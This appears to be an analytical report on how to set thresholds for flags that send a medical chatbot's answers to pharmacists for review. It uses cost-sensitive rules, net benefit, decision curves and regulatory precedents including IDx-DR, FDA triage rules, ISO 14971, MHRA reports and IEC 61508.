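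Reviewers of flagged answers could face the same pressure. If they are liable for what they release but not for what they withhold, they will tend to withhold safe answers too. That would raise the catch rate, but at 20% precision it would also leave many patients waiting for safe advice.

Another objection is that reviewers never see the unflagged answers. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who checks each output, from a human "on the loop", who steps in only when the system escalates a case. They compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem when a student turns up at the office. With Flag B, a clinician is in the loop for 1,977 answers, and the other 8,023 go out unread. If a company calls this output "clinician-reviewed", it is claiming a safeguard that only about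 a fifth of the answers receive.

Goodman and Morgan also worry about the hand-off from AI to doctor, because researchers don't yet know how much information to pass on or how to present it. Either too little or too much can cause the doctor to miss the problem. This is a serious problem for chatbot review. The best argument for having a clinician in the loop is that the clinician knows the patient, but a pharmacist reading a flagged answer at a distance has never met the person who asked. If the man with the sore back hadn't mentioned his warfarin, the pharmacist couldn't have known that the advice to take ibuprofen was dangerous.

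Reviewers are still worth having, since at a catch rate of 70% they stop more than half of the unsafe answers. But an operator should measure that rate instead of assuming that clinicians will notice unsafe answers. One way is to add known unsafe answers to the review queue and block them from reaching patients. If reviewers stop 70 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%, which at 80% recall means the system stops between 48% and 62% of unsafe answers. The planted answers have to be as subtle as real ones and rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them, or the measured rate will be too high.

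## How should the threshold be chosen when misses cost more than false alarms?

An operator should flag an answer whenever the harm a review would prevent, on average, outweighs the burden of doing the review. When misses are much worse than false alarms, this rule gives a low threshold and low precision. A flag with 83% precision in real use therefore probably misses answers that someone should read.

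### The cost rule

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being unsafe, and an unsafe answer that gets through does harm L. A review costs c, and the reviewer has a chance e of preventing the harm (the catch rate from the previous section). Reviewing the answer prevents p × e × L of harm on average, so it is worth doing if

p > c / (e × L)

Harm and cost must be measured in the same unit, and one review is convenient. If an unsafe answer does as much harm as 100 reviews cost (L = 100c) and reviewers stop 70% of the unsafe answers they read, the cut-off is 1/70, or 1.4%. At two minutes a review, this equates the harm of an unsafe answer with three hours and twenty minutes of a pharmacist's time. That is a lot for a missing warning about drowsiness and very little for a fatal bleed, so 1.4% is only an illustration.

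*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The probability of an unsafe answer at which a review becomes worthwhile depends only on the costs. The base rate and the detector affect how probable it is that a given answer is unsafe, but they don't change this cut-off.

The cut-off should be higher when reviewers are less reliable, because each review is less likely to stop an unsafe answer. If reviewers stopped only 42% of unsafe answers, as the Penda clinicians did with harmful advice, the cut-off would be 2.4%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows the same effect with a drug that prevents heart attacks but has a 1% risk of an equally bad side effect. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth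 giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the cut-off is 5%.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the rule to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, so finding a cancer has a benefit of 80. An unnecessary operation causes severe complications in 5%. The cut-off is then 5 / (5 + 80), or 6%. (The 5 appears in the bottom line because their benefit already subtracts the cost of intervening.)

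If doctors instead used a threshold of 41%, the share of women in the data who had cancer, ADNEX would have 83% precision and 83% recall. At 6%, precision is 64% and recall is 98%. Per 1,000 women, the lower threshold finds about 62 more cancers and raises about 160 more false alarms, or fewer than three for each extra cancer. The estimated harms would justify up to sixteen, so in this example the 83% precision comes from setting the threshold much too high.

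### Average and marginal precision

Before applying the 1.4% cut-off to Flag B's detector, the operator has to adjust for the stream's base rate. A detector calibrated on a half-unsafe test set gives scores that are too high for a stream where 5% of answers are unsafe. Elkan shows how to convert a probability to a new base rate, which here means dividing each answer's odds of being unsafe by 19, the number of safe answers for each unsafe one on the stream. A probability of 1.4% on the stream corresponds to a score of about 0.22. An operator who set the threshold at 0.014 instead would flag 93% of all answers.

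Under the normal-curve model, a threshold of 0.22 results in about 95% recall and a 42% false-positive rate. The detector flags about 4,490 of the 10,000 answers, and its precision is 11%.

This low precision is compatible with the rule because precision is an average over all flagged answers, including those with very high scores, while the rule concerns only the flagged answer just above the threshold. The chance that this answer is unsafe is the marginal precision, which is always lower than the average if the detector ranks answers sensibly.

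| Flag B's detector on the stream | Answers flagged | Unsafe answers caught | Precision of all flags | Chance that the last answer flagged is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold set for 83% precision | 66 | 55 | 83% | 72% |
| 80% recall | 1,977 | 400 | 20% | 5.6% |
| Cost rule (95% recall) | 4,490 | 474 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 99% recall | 7,110 | 495 | 7% | 0.4% |

In the top row, answers with a 70% chance of being unsafe go to patients unread. Requiring 83% precision from this detector would mean missing 445 of the 500 unsafe answers. Moving from 80% recall to the cost rule's threshold means reading about 34 more answers for each extra unsafe one caught, or 49 for each one stopped, which is worthwhile if stopping one is worth 100 reviews.

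Even Flag A's threshold is too strict under these costs, because an answer that barely meets it has a 39% chance of being unsafe. The cost rule would lower the threshold, raising recall to 98% and reducing precision to 31%. Reviewers would read 1,079 more answers and find 89 more unsafe ones. Flag A's current threshold would be right only if missing an unsafe answer were less harmful than spending about seven minutes of a pharmacist's time on four reviews.

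### Net benefit

A hospital also needs to know whether a flag is better than having no detector at all. Net benefit puts catches and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = unsafe answers caught − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the cut-off from the cost rule. When t is 1/70, the multiplier is 1/69, so 69 false alarms cancel out one catch. Flag B's net benefit on the stream is 400 − 1,577/69, or about 377, the same as that of a flag that caught 377 unsafe answers with no false alarms.

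Sending all 10,000 answers to reviewers catches all 500 unsafe ones, with 9,500 false alarms, for a net benefit of 362. Flag B is barely better than this, although its detector would have a net benefit of 415 at the threshold the cost rule recommends.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare a new blood test with a biopsy for every man. Among 100 men with raised levels of a prostate marker, 25 have an aggressive cancer. The test is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. Suppose a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, so t is 10% and nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The test then has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, while a biopsy for every man has 25 − 75/9, or 16.7. The test has 88% recall and spares 25 healthy men a biopsy, but patients would do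 slightly better if every man had one.

The reason is that 3 of the 28 men with a negative result have cancer. Their average risk is 10.7%, above the urologist's cut-off, so they should have a biopsy too. Likewise, any flag beats flagging nothing if its precision is above the cut-off, and beats flagging everything if its residual risk is below the cut-off. Flag B only narrowly beats flagging everything because its residual risk is 1.25%, just under the 1.4% cut-off. A hospital that reports precision alone has checked only that its flag beats flagging nothing, which is the easier test to pass when misses are much worse than false alarms.

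### Decision curves

People disagree about L, so it makes sense to calculate net benefit for a range of L values. A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), using it to compare models that predict the spread of prostate cancer. The table gives points on the curves for Flag B's detector on the stream.

| Reviews that catching one unsafe answer is worth (e × L / c) | Cut-off | Flag B at 80% recall | Same detector, threshold set by the cost rule | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
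| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 225 | 246 | −556 | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 317 | 318 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2% | 368 | 394 | 306 | 0 |
| 70 | 1.4% | 377 | 415 | 362 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 384 | 435 | 404 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 398 | 491 | 490 | 0 |

Flag B's fixed threshold is close to ideal if catching an unsafe answer is worth about 20 reviews. If a catch is worth more than 80 reviews, the hospital would do better to review every answer than to keep that threshold. At 1,000 reviews per catch, even the best threshold saves almost nothing compared with full review.

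The threshold has to come from a judgement about harms, and the detector's curve then shows whether the detector is useful at that threshold. Vickers and colleagues warn in their 2019 guide against choosing the threshold where a model's curve is highest above the others.

### A cap on residual risk

Some hospitals may not want to put a price on harm and can instead limit the residual risk, for example to 1 unsafe answer in 1,000 unflagged ones. This limit is easy to explain to patients, but Flag B's detector would have to flag about 82% of all answers to meet it, under the normal-curve model at a 5% base rate. Its recall would be 99.6% and its false-positive rate 81%. Of the 10,000 answers, 1,827 would go out unread, and about two of those would be unsafe.

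The cap also does not account for the unsafe answers that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of the 498 unsafe answers that the detector flags, they let through about 149. Compared with the cost rule's threshold, the cap adds about 3,680 reviews and stops 17 more unsafe answers, which is more than 200 reviews for each. A hospital that chooses this cap is acting as if the harm from one unsafe answer equaled the cost of 680 reviews. That view may be reasonable, but it is better to state it openly.

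No threshold can make this limit cheap with this detector. A hospital that can't read 82% of its answers has to change something else:

| Change | Share of answers flagged to meet the limit |
| --- | --- |
| None: Flag B's detector, 5% of answers unsafe | 82% |
| Safer medical model: 1% of answers unsafe | 41% |
| Better detector: the one behind Flag A | 18% |

If neither improvement is available, the hospital has to review every answer or offer the service only for questions where unsafe answers are rarer. Full review is also the only option if the detector gives some unsafe answers the lowest possible score, as happened with the models that were consistently wrong. The 82% is uncertain because it depends on the extreme tail of the normal curve, where real scores are least likely to follow that curve. Showing 99.6% recall with 95% confidence would take about 750 unsafe test answers with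 no misses.

### Are extra false alarms negligible?

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, argue that the harm from extra false alarms is "negligible" compared with that from a missed diagnosis. When training image classifiers, they multiply the usual penalty by 20 for calling a malignant image benign and by 5 for calling a benign image malignant. On a set of skin images, missed malignant lesions fell from 121 to 56 out of 307, while false alarms rose from 176 to 252.

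That is 76 more false alarms for 65 more cancers caught, or barely more than one each. On these figures the claim looks right, since few people would refuse one extra check to find a cancer. (The ratio is approximate. The paper's error counts and accuracy figures imply test sets of about 2,150 images for one classifier and 1,750 for the other, though both should have used the same set.)

But malignant lesions made up roughly one in six of these images. With ten times as many benign lesions and the same error rates, each extra cancer caught would come with about 12 extra false alarms. Raising the recall of Flag B's detector from 80% to 95% adds 34 reviews for each extra catch. Whether the extra false alarms are negligible depends on the base rate and the detector as well as on how bad a miss is.

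Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates don't apply the claim consistently either. With no extra penalty for false alarms, their classifier missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions, but they rejected that version because it called most images malignant. If false alarms did almost no harm, it would have been the best version. They also acknowledge unnecessary biopsies, alarm fatigue and "severe psychological and financial costs". Their practical advice, which is more careful than the claim, is to set the penalty for misses by the severity of the disease, then adjust the penalty for false alarms to stay within the highest tolerable false-positive rate.

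It is also unclear how much the special training helps, because the paper compares it with four other training methods but not with an ordinary classifier with a lower threshold. Elkan recommends that simpler approach, training the classifier normally and then applying the costs to its probability estimates.

### Limited reviewers and delayed answers

The cost rule assumes that a hospital can always add another review at the same cost. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,977 answers, but the cost rule sets a threshold that flags 4,490. If they read flagged answers in order of arrival, they will see about 209 unsafe ones. With the threshold at 80% recall, they would see 400 in the same time. Reading the answers with the highest risk scores first would also give 400, so a hospital with too few reviewers should do that or raise the threshold.

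Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit that remains under such a limit. Their example is a model that recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false positive worse. A hospital could similarly call in an off-duty pharmacist to review the highest-scoring answers, with a higher cut-off for those extra reviews.

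Holding back a good answer can also harm the patient waiting for it. A parent who asks whether a feverish baby needs to go to hospital may not be able to wait until morning. The no-action result in *First, do NOHARM* showed that giving no answer isn't a safe default. Wynants and colleagues make a related point about waiting lists, where false positives delay care for the patients who need it.

These harms belong in c. If the delay from each flag is as harmful as the cost of four reviews, the total cost of a flag is five reviews and the cut-off rises from 1.4% to 7.1%. The optimal recall for Flag B's detector then drops from 95% to 76%, and precision rises to 23%. A quick review service can therefore justify a much lower threshold than a slow one, even with the same detector and the same judgement of how bad a miss is.

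### Who decides how bad a miss is?

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two harms as subjective, varying among clinicians and among patients. Wynants and colleagues add that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' and that patients' views matter more. A chatbot company also has a conflict of interest. It pays for the reviews, but the patient suffers the harm, so a company that sets L alone has a financial reason to set it low.

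It is enough to choose a range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers and colleagues (2016) describe how a urologist might do this. He would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a threshold of 10%, but he knows colleagues who would go down to 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. At the upper end, he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer were above 20%.

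A hospital could similarly ask pharmacists and patients how many answers someone should read to find one that is unsafe. If the replies ranged from 20 to 200, the cut-off would lie between 5% and 0.5%. The best recall for Flag B's detector would then lie between 82% and 99%, and the review load between 21% and 67% of answers. Even this wide range rules out any threshold that gives the detector 83% precision on the stream.

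A single L is also too crude when some errors are far worse than others. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case, as when a bank loses the full amount of each fraudulent card payment it approves. If the harm from a wrong insulin dose equals the cost of 1,000 reviews, the cut-off for that error is 0.14%. If the harm from a minor omission equals the cost of 10 reviews, the cut-off is 14%. An operator could use a lower threshold for questions about insulin than for questions about hay fever, provided the detector's probabilities are reliable within each topic.

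### Two-stage review

A detector that needs little computing can pass suspicious answers to a more precise one, so that people read only the answers both have flagged. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some computing instead of a pharmacist's time, so the first threshold can be low.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. One detector, which takes little compute, is a probe that reads the internal values of Llama-3.3-70B. The other, which takes more, is a separate language model that reads the text. Both are meant to flag conversations where a bad answer could have serious consequences, including medical conversations. This differs from flagging unsafe answers, since a conversation about chest pain is high-stakes even when the reply is good.

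At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. The combined system gave the language model only the conversations with probe scores nearest the middle, then averaged the two scores. One language model did as well reading the least certain 40% of cases as reading all of them. The combined system typically matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but it didn't beat the best language model used alone.

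The gain in precision depends on whether the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose Flag B's detector is set at 95% recall and passes its flags to a second detector of the same quality, set at 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, giving 85.5% recall and a 13% false-positive rate. Reviewers would read about 1,650 answers at 26% precision, whereas the first detector alone would have to flag about 2,570 answers to reach the same recall.

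Adding the two detectors' risk scores would do better still, because a strict two-stage system discards any answer that either detector scores as safe, even if the other scores it as almost certainly dangerous. If both detectors scored every answer and their errors were independent, reviewers would need to read only about 1,060 answers to reach the same recall.

The errors of real detectors are rarely independent. When Phillips and colleagues combined two scores, performance usually improved only a little and sometimes got worse. Two detectors that process the same text may both miss the absence of a warning, and requiring both to flag an answer can't catch an omission that the first one missed.

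## What error rates have regulators and safety standards accepted?

US, EU and British regulators don't appear to have set a minimum precision or recall for flags on AI-generated medical text. The nearest precedents are US rules for software that reads medical images. Under those rules, the FDA has authorised a system that misses about one case in eight, partly because of what happens to the patients it misses.

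### An AI that diagnoses without a doctor

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Nobody checks its negative results, so it resembles a flag on chatbot answers more closely than most medical software does.

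*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The company behind the system paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software so that the company couldn't change it. Expert readers graded separate, better photographs of the same eyes. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had retinopathy beyond the mild stage.

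| Measure | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) | Level the trial had to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 75% |
| Specificity (1 − false-positive rate) | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 77.5% |

The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not prove that figure as a minimum. The trial defined success as ruling out the much lower levels in the last column. With 198 diseased patients, finding about 161 (81%) would have been enough to rule out 75%. A flag that caught 80% of 198 cases would have narrowly failed.

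An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed much of the drop in the trial to a stricter comparison. In the laboratory, the experts graded the same photographs that the software saw, while in the trial they graded wider, three-dimensional photographs. A detector for chatbot answers could lose recall in the same way if clinicians labelled the answers using the patient's full record instead of the text alone.

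### Why the endpoints were sensitivity and specificity

IDx-DR's precision in the trial was 73%, since 173 of its 238 positive results were correct. That figure depended on whom the clinics recruited. Partway through, they began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would have enough cases. About 32% of those patients had the disease, compared with 19% of the others. The table applies the reported sensitivity and specificity to both groups and to two lower base rates.

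| Share of patients with the disease | Precision | Share of negative results that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% (recruits with high blood sugar) | 81% | 6.1% |
| 19% (other recruits) | 69% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.7% |

If the trial had used precision as its endpoint, the company could have improved the result by recruiting a larger share of patients with the disease. Precision would have reached 83% with the disease present in about a third of patients.

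Recruiting sicker patients affects sensitivity and specificity only if it changes the mix of mild and severe cases. The trial adjusted its specificity figure for this. Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a "patient safety criterion" because the system is mainly meant to find people who need further examination. Specificity determines how many healthy people get a needless referral.

The FDA's rule for this type of software requires developers to measure sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, each with a confidence interval, but it sets no minimum for any of them. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the rule along with the FDA's summary of its decision.

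### Why the FDA accepted the misses

The FDA's summary gives two main reasons for tolerating missed cases. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may still find it in time, and people with diabetes should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, which weakens the second reason. But poor attendance is also a good reason to use the software, since many patients would otherwise have no eye examination at all.

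Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were also mild. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies, eye doctors examining patients directly had found between 33% and 73% of cases, so the software compared well with them.

These arguments are much harder to make for a medical chatbot. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin may bleed within days, and nobody will recheck the chatbot's answer next year. Developers of flags rarely report recall by severity, so a hospital usually can't tell whether the missed errors are mild. A developer who cited IDx-DR as a precedent for 80% recall would need evidence on both points.

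The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A chatbot company that did the same would have a financial reason to care about the answers its detector missed.

### Radiology scans that nobody flags

Radiology triage software works much more like a flag. It analyses scans as they arrive and notifies a doctor when one appears to show an urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain. The FDA created a category for this software in 2018, when it authorised a product called ContaCT, and published the rule (21 CFR 892.2080) in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020).

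A developer has to show "effective triage", for instance that doctors get to urgent scans sooner, and report the underlying algorithm's accuracy with its statistical uncertainty. The test set needs enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different machines, to estimate performance in each. Most of the detector papers report less than this, but the rule again sets no minimum sensitivity or precision.

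The rule doesn't let the software remove a scan from the radiologists' reading queue, so they read every scan whether or not the software flags it. A miss therefore usually delays the diagnosis rather than preventing it. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed and the software flags 80% of those 500. If radiologists later spot 95% of the 100 bleeds it missed, five go unnoticed. If a flag with the same recall screened chatbot answers and no one reviewed the unflagged ones, all 100 missed answers would reach patients.

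Delay can still be dangerous, and the FDA lists late or incorrect treatment among the risks. It also lists the risk that a notification about one patient will push other patients' scans down the queue.

An operator could copy the radiology safeguard by having clinicians read every answer, starting with the flagged ones, but the flag is meant to spare them that work. Unless clinicians read every answer, these rules don't support a claim that 80% recall is safe enough.

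### What counts as acceptable risk under ISO 14971

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It lists the ways the device could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then reduces the risks, first through safer design, next through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings to users. A manufacturer following this order would try to make the medical model safer before adding a flag.

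The standard uses "residual risk" to mean any risk of harm that remains after all these measures, which is much broader than the share of unflagged answers that are unsafe. With Flag A and a 70% catch rate, for example, 220 unsafe answers still reach patients. If one in 50 of those led to serious harm, about four patients would be seriously harmed. The one in 50 is invented, but a manufacturer would have to estimate such a figure, and neither precision nor recall provides it.

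The manufacturer compares the estimated risk with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, it can proceed only if the medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence after release and revise its estimates.

British law similarly requires a device's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). This approach can account for severity, reviewers and delay, which a fixed minimum recall can't. Its weakness is that the company has a conflict of interest over how much harm is acceptable.

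### What US, EU and UK regulators ask for now

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software for clinicians from device regulation (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). One condition of the exemption is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

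The FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance covers which software counts as a device, not how often software may be wrong. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

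A tool that shows a doctor its sources can meet the condition about independent review, but an unflagged chatbot answer can't, because no professional sees it. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to software for patients or caregivers that meets the definition of a device. A patient chatbot would therefore probably not be exempt even if a pharmacist read the flagged fifth of its answers.

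Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or a minimum level. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

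The MHRA has come closest to discussing a numerical limit for AI-generated text. At a workshop it ran in February 2025, clinicians, developers and regulators suggested that manufacturers could set an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitor it afterwards. They didn't propose a figure, and the workshop report isn't formal MHRA policy.

A limit on hallucinations alone does not account for missing information, as test results for one product at the workshop showed. SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while a general GPT model produced 6 in 80. But in 35 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline wrongly responded that it lacked the information to answer, which the general model never did. Clinicians can at least see a refusal like this, whereas a warning missing from an otherwise good answer is not visible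 to them. Participants thought that missing information could be as harmful as a hallucination, or worse.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives a precision of 0.989 in real use for TORTUS, which drafts notes from medical consultations. This figure seems to describe the content of the notes, not a flag, so it isn't comparable with Flag A's 83%. Some of the MHRA's advisers thought that transcription software should make fewer than one error in 100, which is slightly better than 0.989. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. The group preferred a framework that combines how often errors occur with how severe they are to a single precision figure.

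The programme also tested two of TORTUS's safety mechanisms in a simulation and in real use. One, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both. The other, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, did well in the simulation but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model. A detector tested on planted errors could similarly do worse in real use if real errors are of a different kind.

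The report warns that reviewers may check less carefully as software proves reliable, so a manufacturer shouldn't treat human review as a fixed safeguard. It mentions review time and the amount of editing as possible signs of declining attention. It also describes a tool for hospital discharge summaries whose developers block any planned update that fails set checks, including checks for hallucinations and completeness. An operator using a flag could similarly keep a new medical model offline until the detector's recall on its answers meets a set minimum. The MHRA states that the report isn't formal guidance, so these practices aren't required.

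The MHRA has urged family doctors to use its Yellow Card scheme to report AI inaccuracies that appear after release, according to Pulse Today's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. These reports depend on a doctor noticing the error, so they are less likely to reveal an unsafe answer that went straight to a patient.

### How 80% recall compares with industrial safety limits

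IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits. It covers, for example, a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For protective functions needed no more than once a year, the standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the equivalent recall.

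| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 (highest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A flag with 80% recall misses one error in five, which is twice the one-in-ten failure limit for the lowest safety integrity level. IDx-DR, which misses about one case in eight, would also exceed that limit. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors that Flag A flags, the system as a whole misses 44% of errors.

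Even this comparison is too favorable to the flag, because a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day needs its flag 500 times a day, not once a year. For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and its least strict level allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Flag A would miss about four unsafe answers an hour. But the standard was written with accidents such as explosions in mind, and many unsafe answers would do only mild harm or none.

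Reviewers see only the answers that the detector flags, so an unsafe answer gets through if either the detector or the reviewers fail. The reviewers therefore don't add a second layer of protection in the engineering sense. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, lists independence as one of the properties such a layer should have. If two independent layers each fail one time in 10, both fail together only one time in 100.

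The analogy fails because the causes of failure differ. The probabilities in the table are meant for random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves, and they can reduce the risk by testing it regularly or fitting a second one. Software faults are systematic, so the same input produces the same failure. The detector's 20% miss rate is an average over different answers. If it misses the warfarin answer once, it will miss every identical copy, and so will a second copy of the detector.

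IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults mainly through requirements on how engineers design, build and check the system. *SIL Methodology*, a guide from the equipment manufacturer ABB, stresses that showing a system meets its target level takes far more than a calculated failure rate. A measured recall of 91% therefore wouldn't be enough on its own to show that a detector meets even the lowest level.

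The standard's method for choosing a target is more useful for medical flags than its numbers. Engineers estimate how often harm would occur without protection and decide how often they can tolerate it. Dividing the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate gives the highest acceptable failure rate. If 500 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and a hospital will tolerate 25 reaching patients, the detector and reviewers together may miss at most 5% of the unsafe answers. Reviewers who stop 70% of the unsafe answers they read can't meet that target even with a perfect detector. The hospital would need better reviewers, or a medical model that gave no more than about 83 unsafe answers in 10,000.
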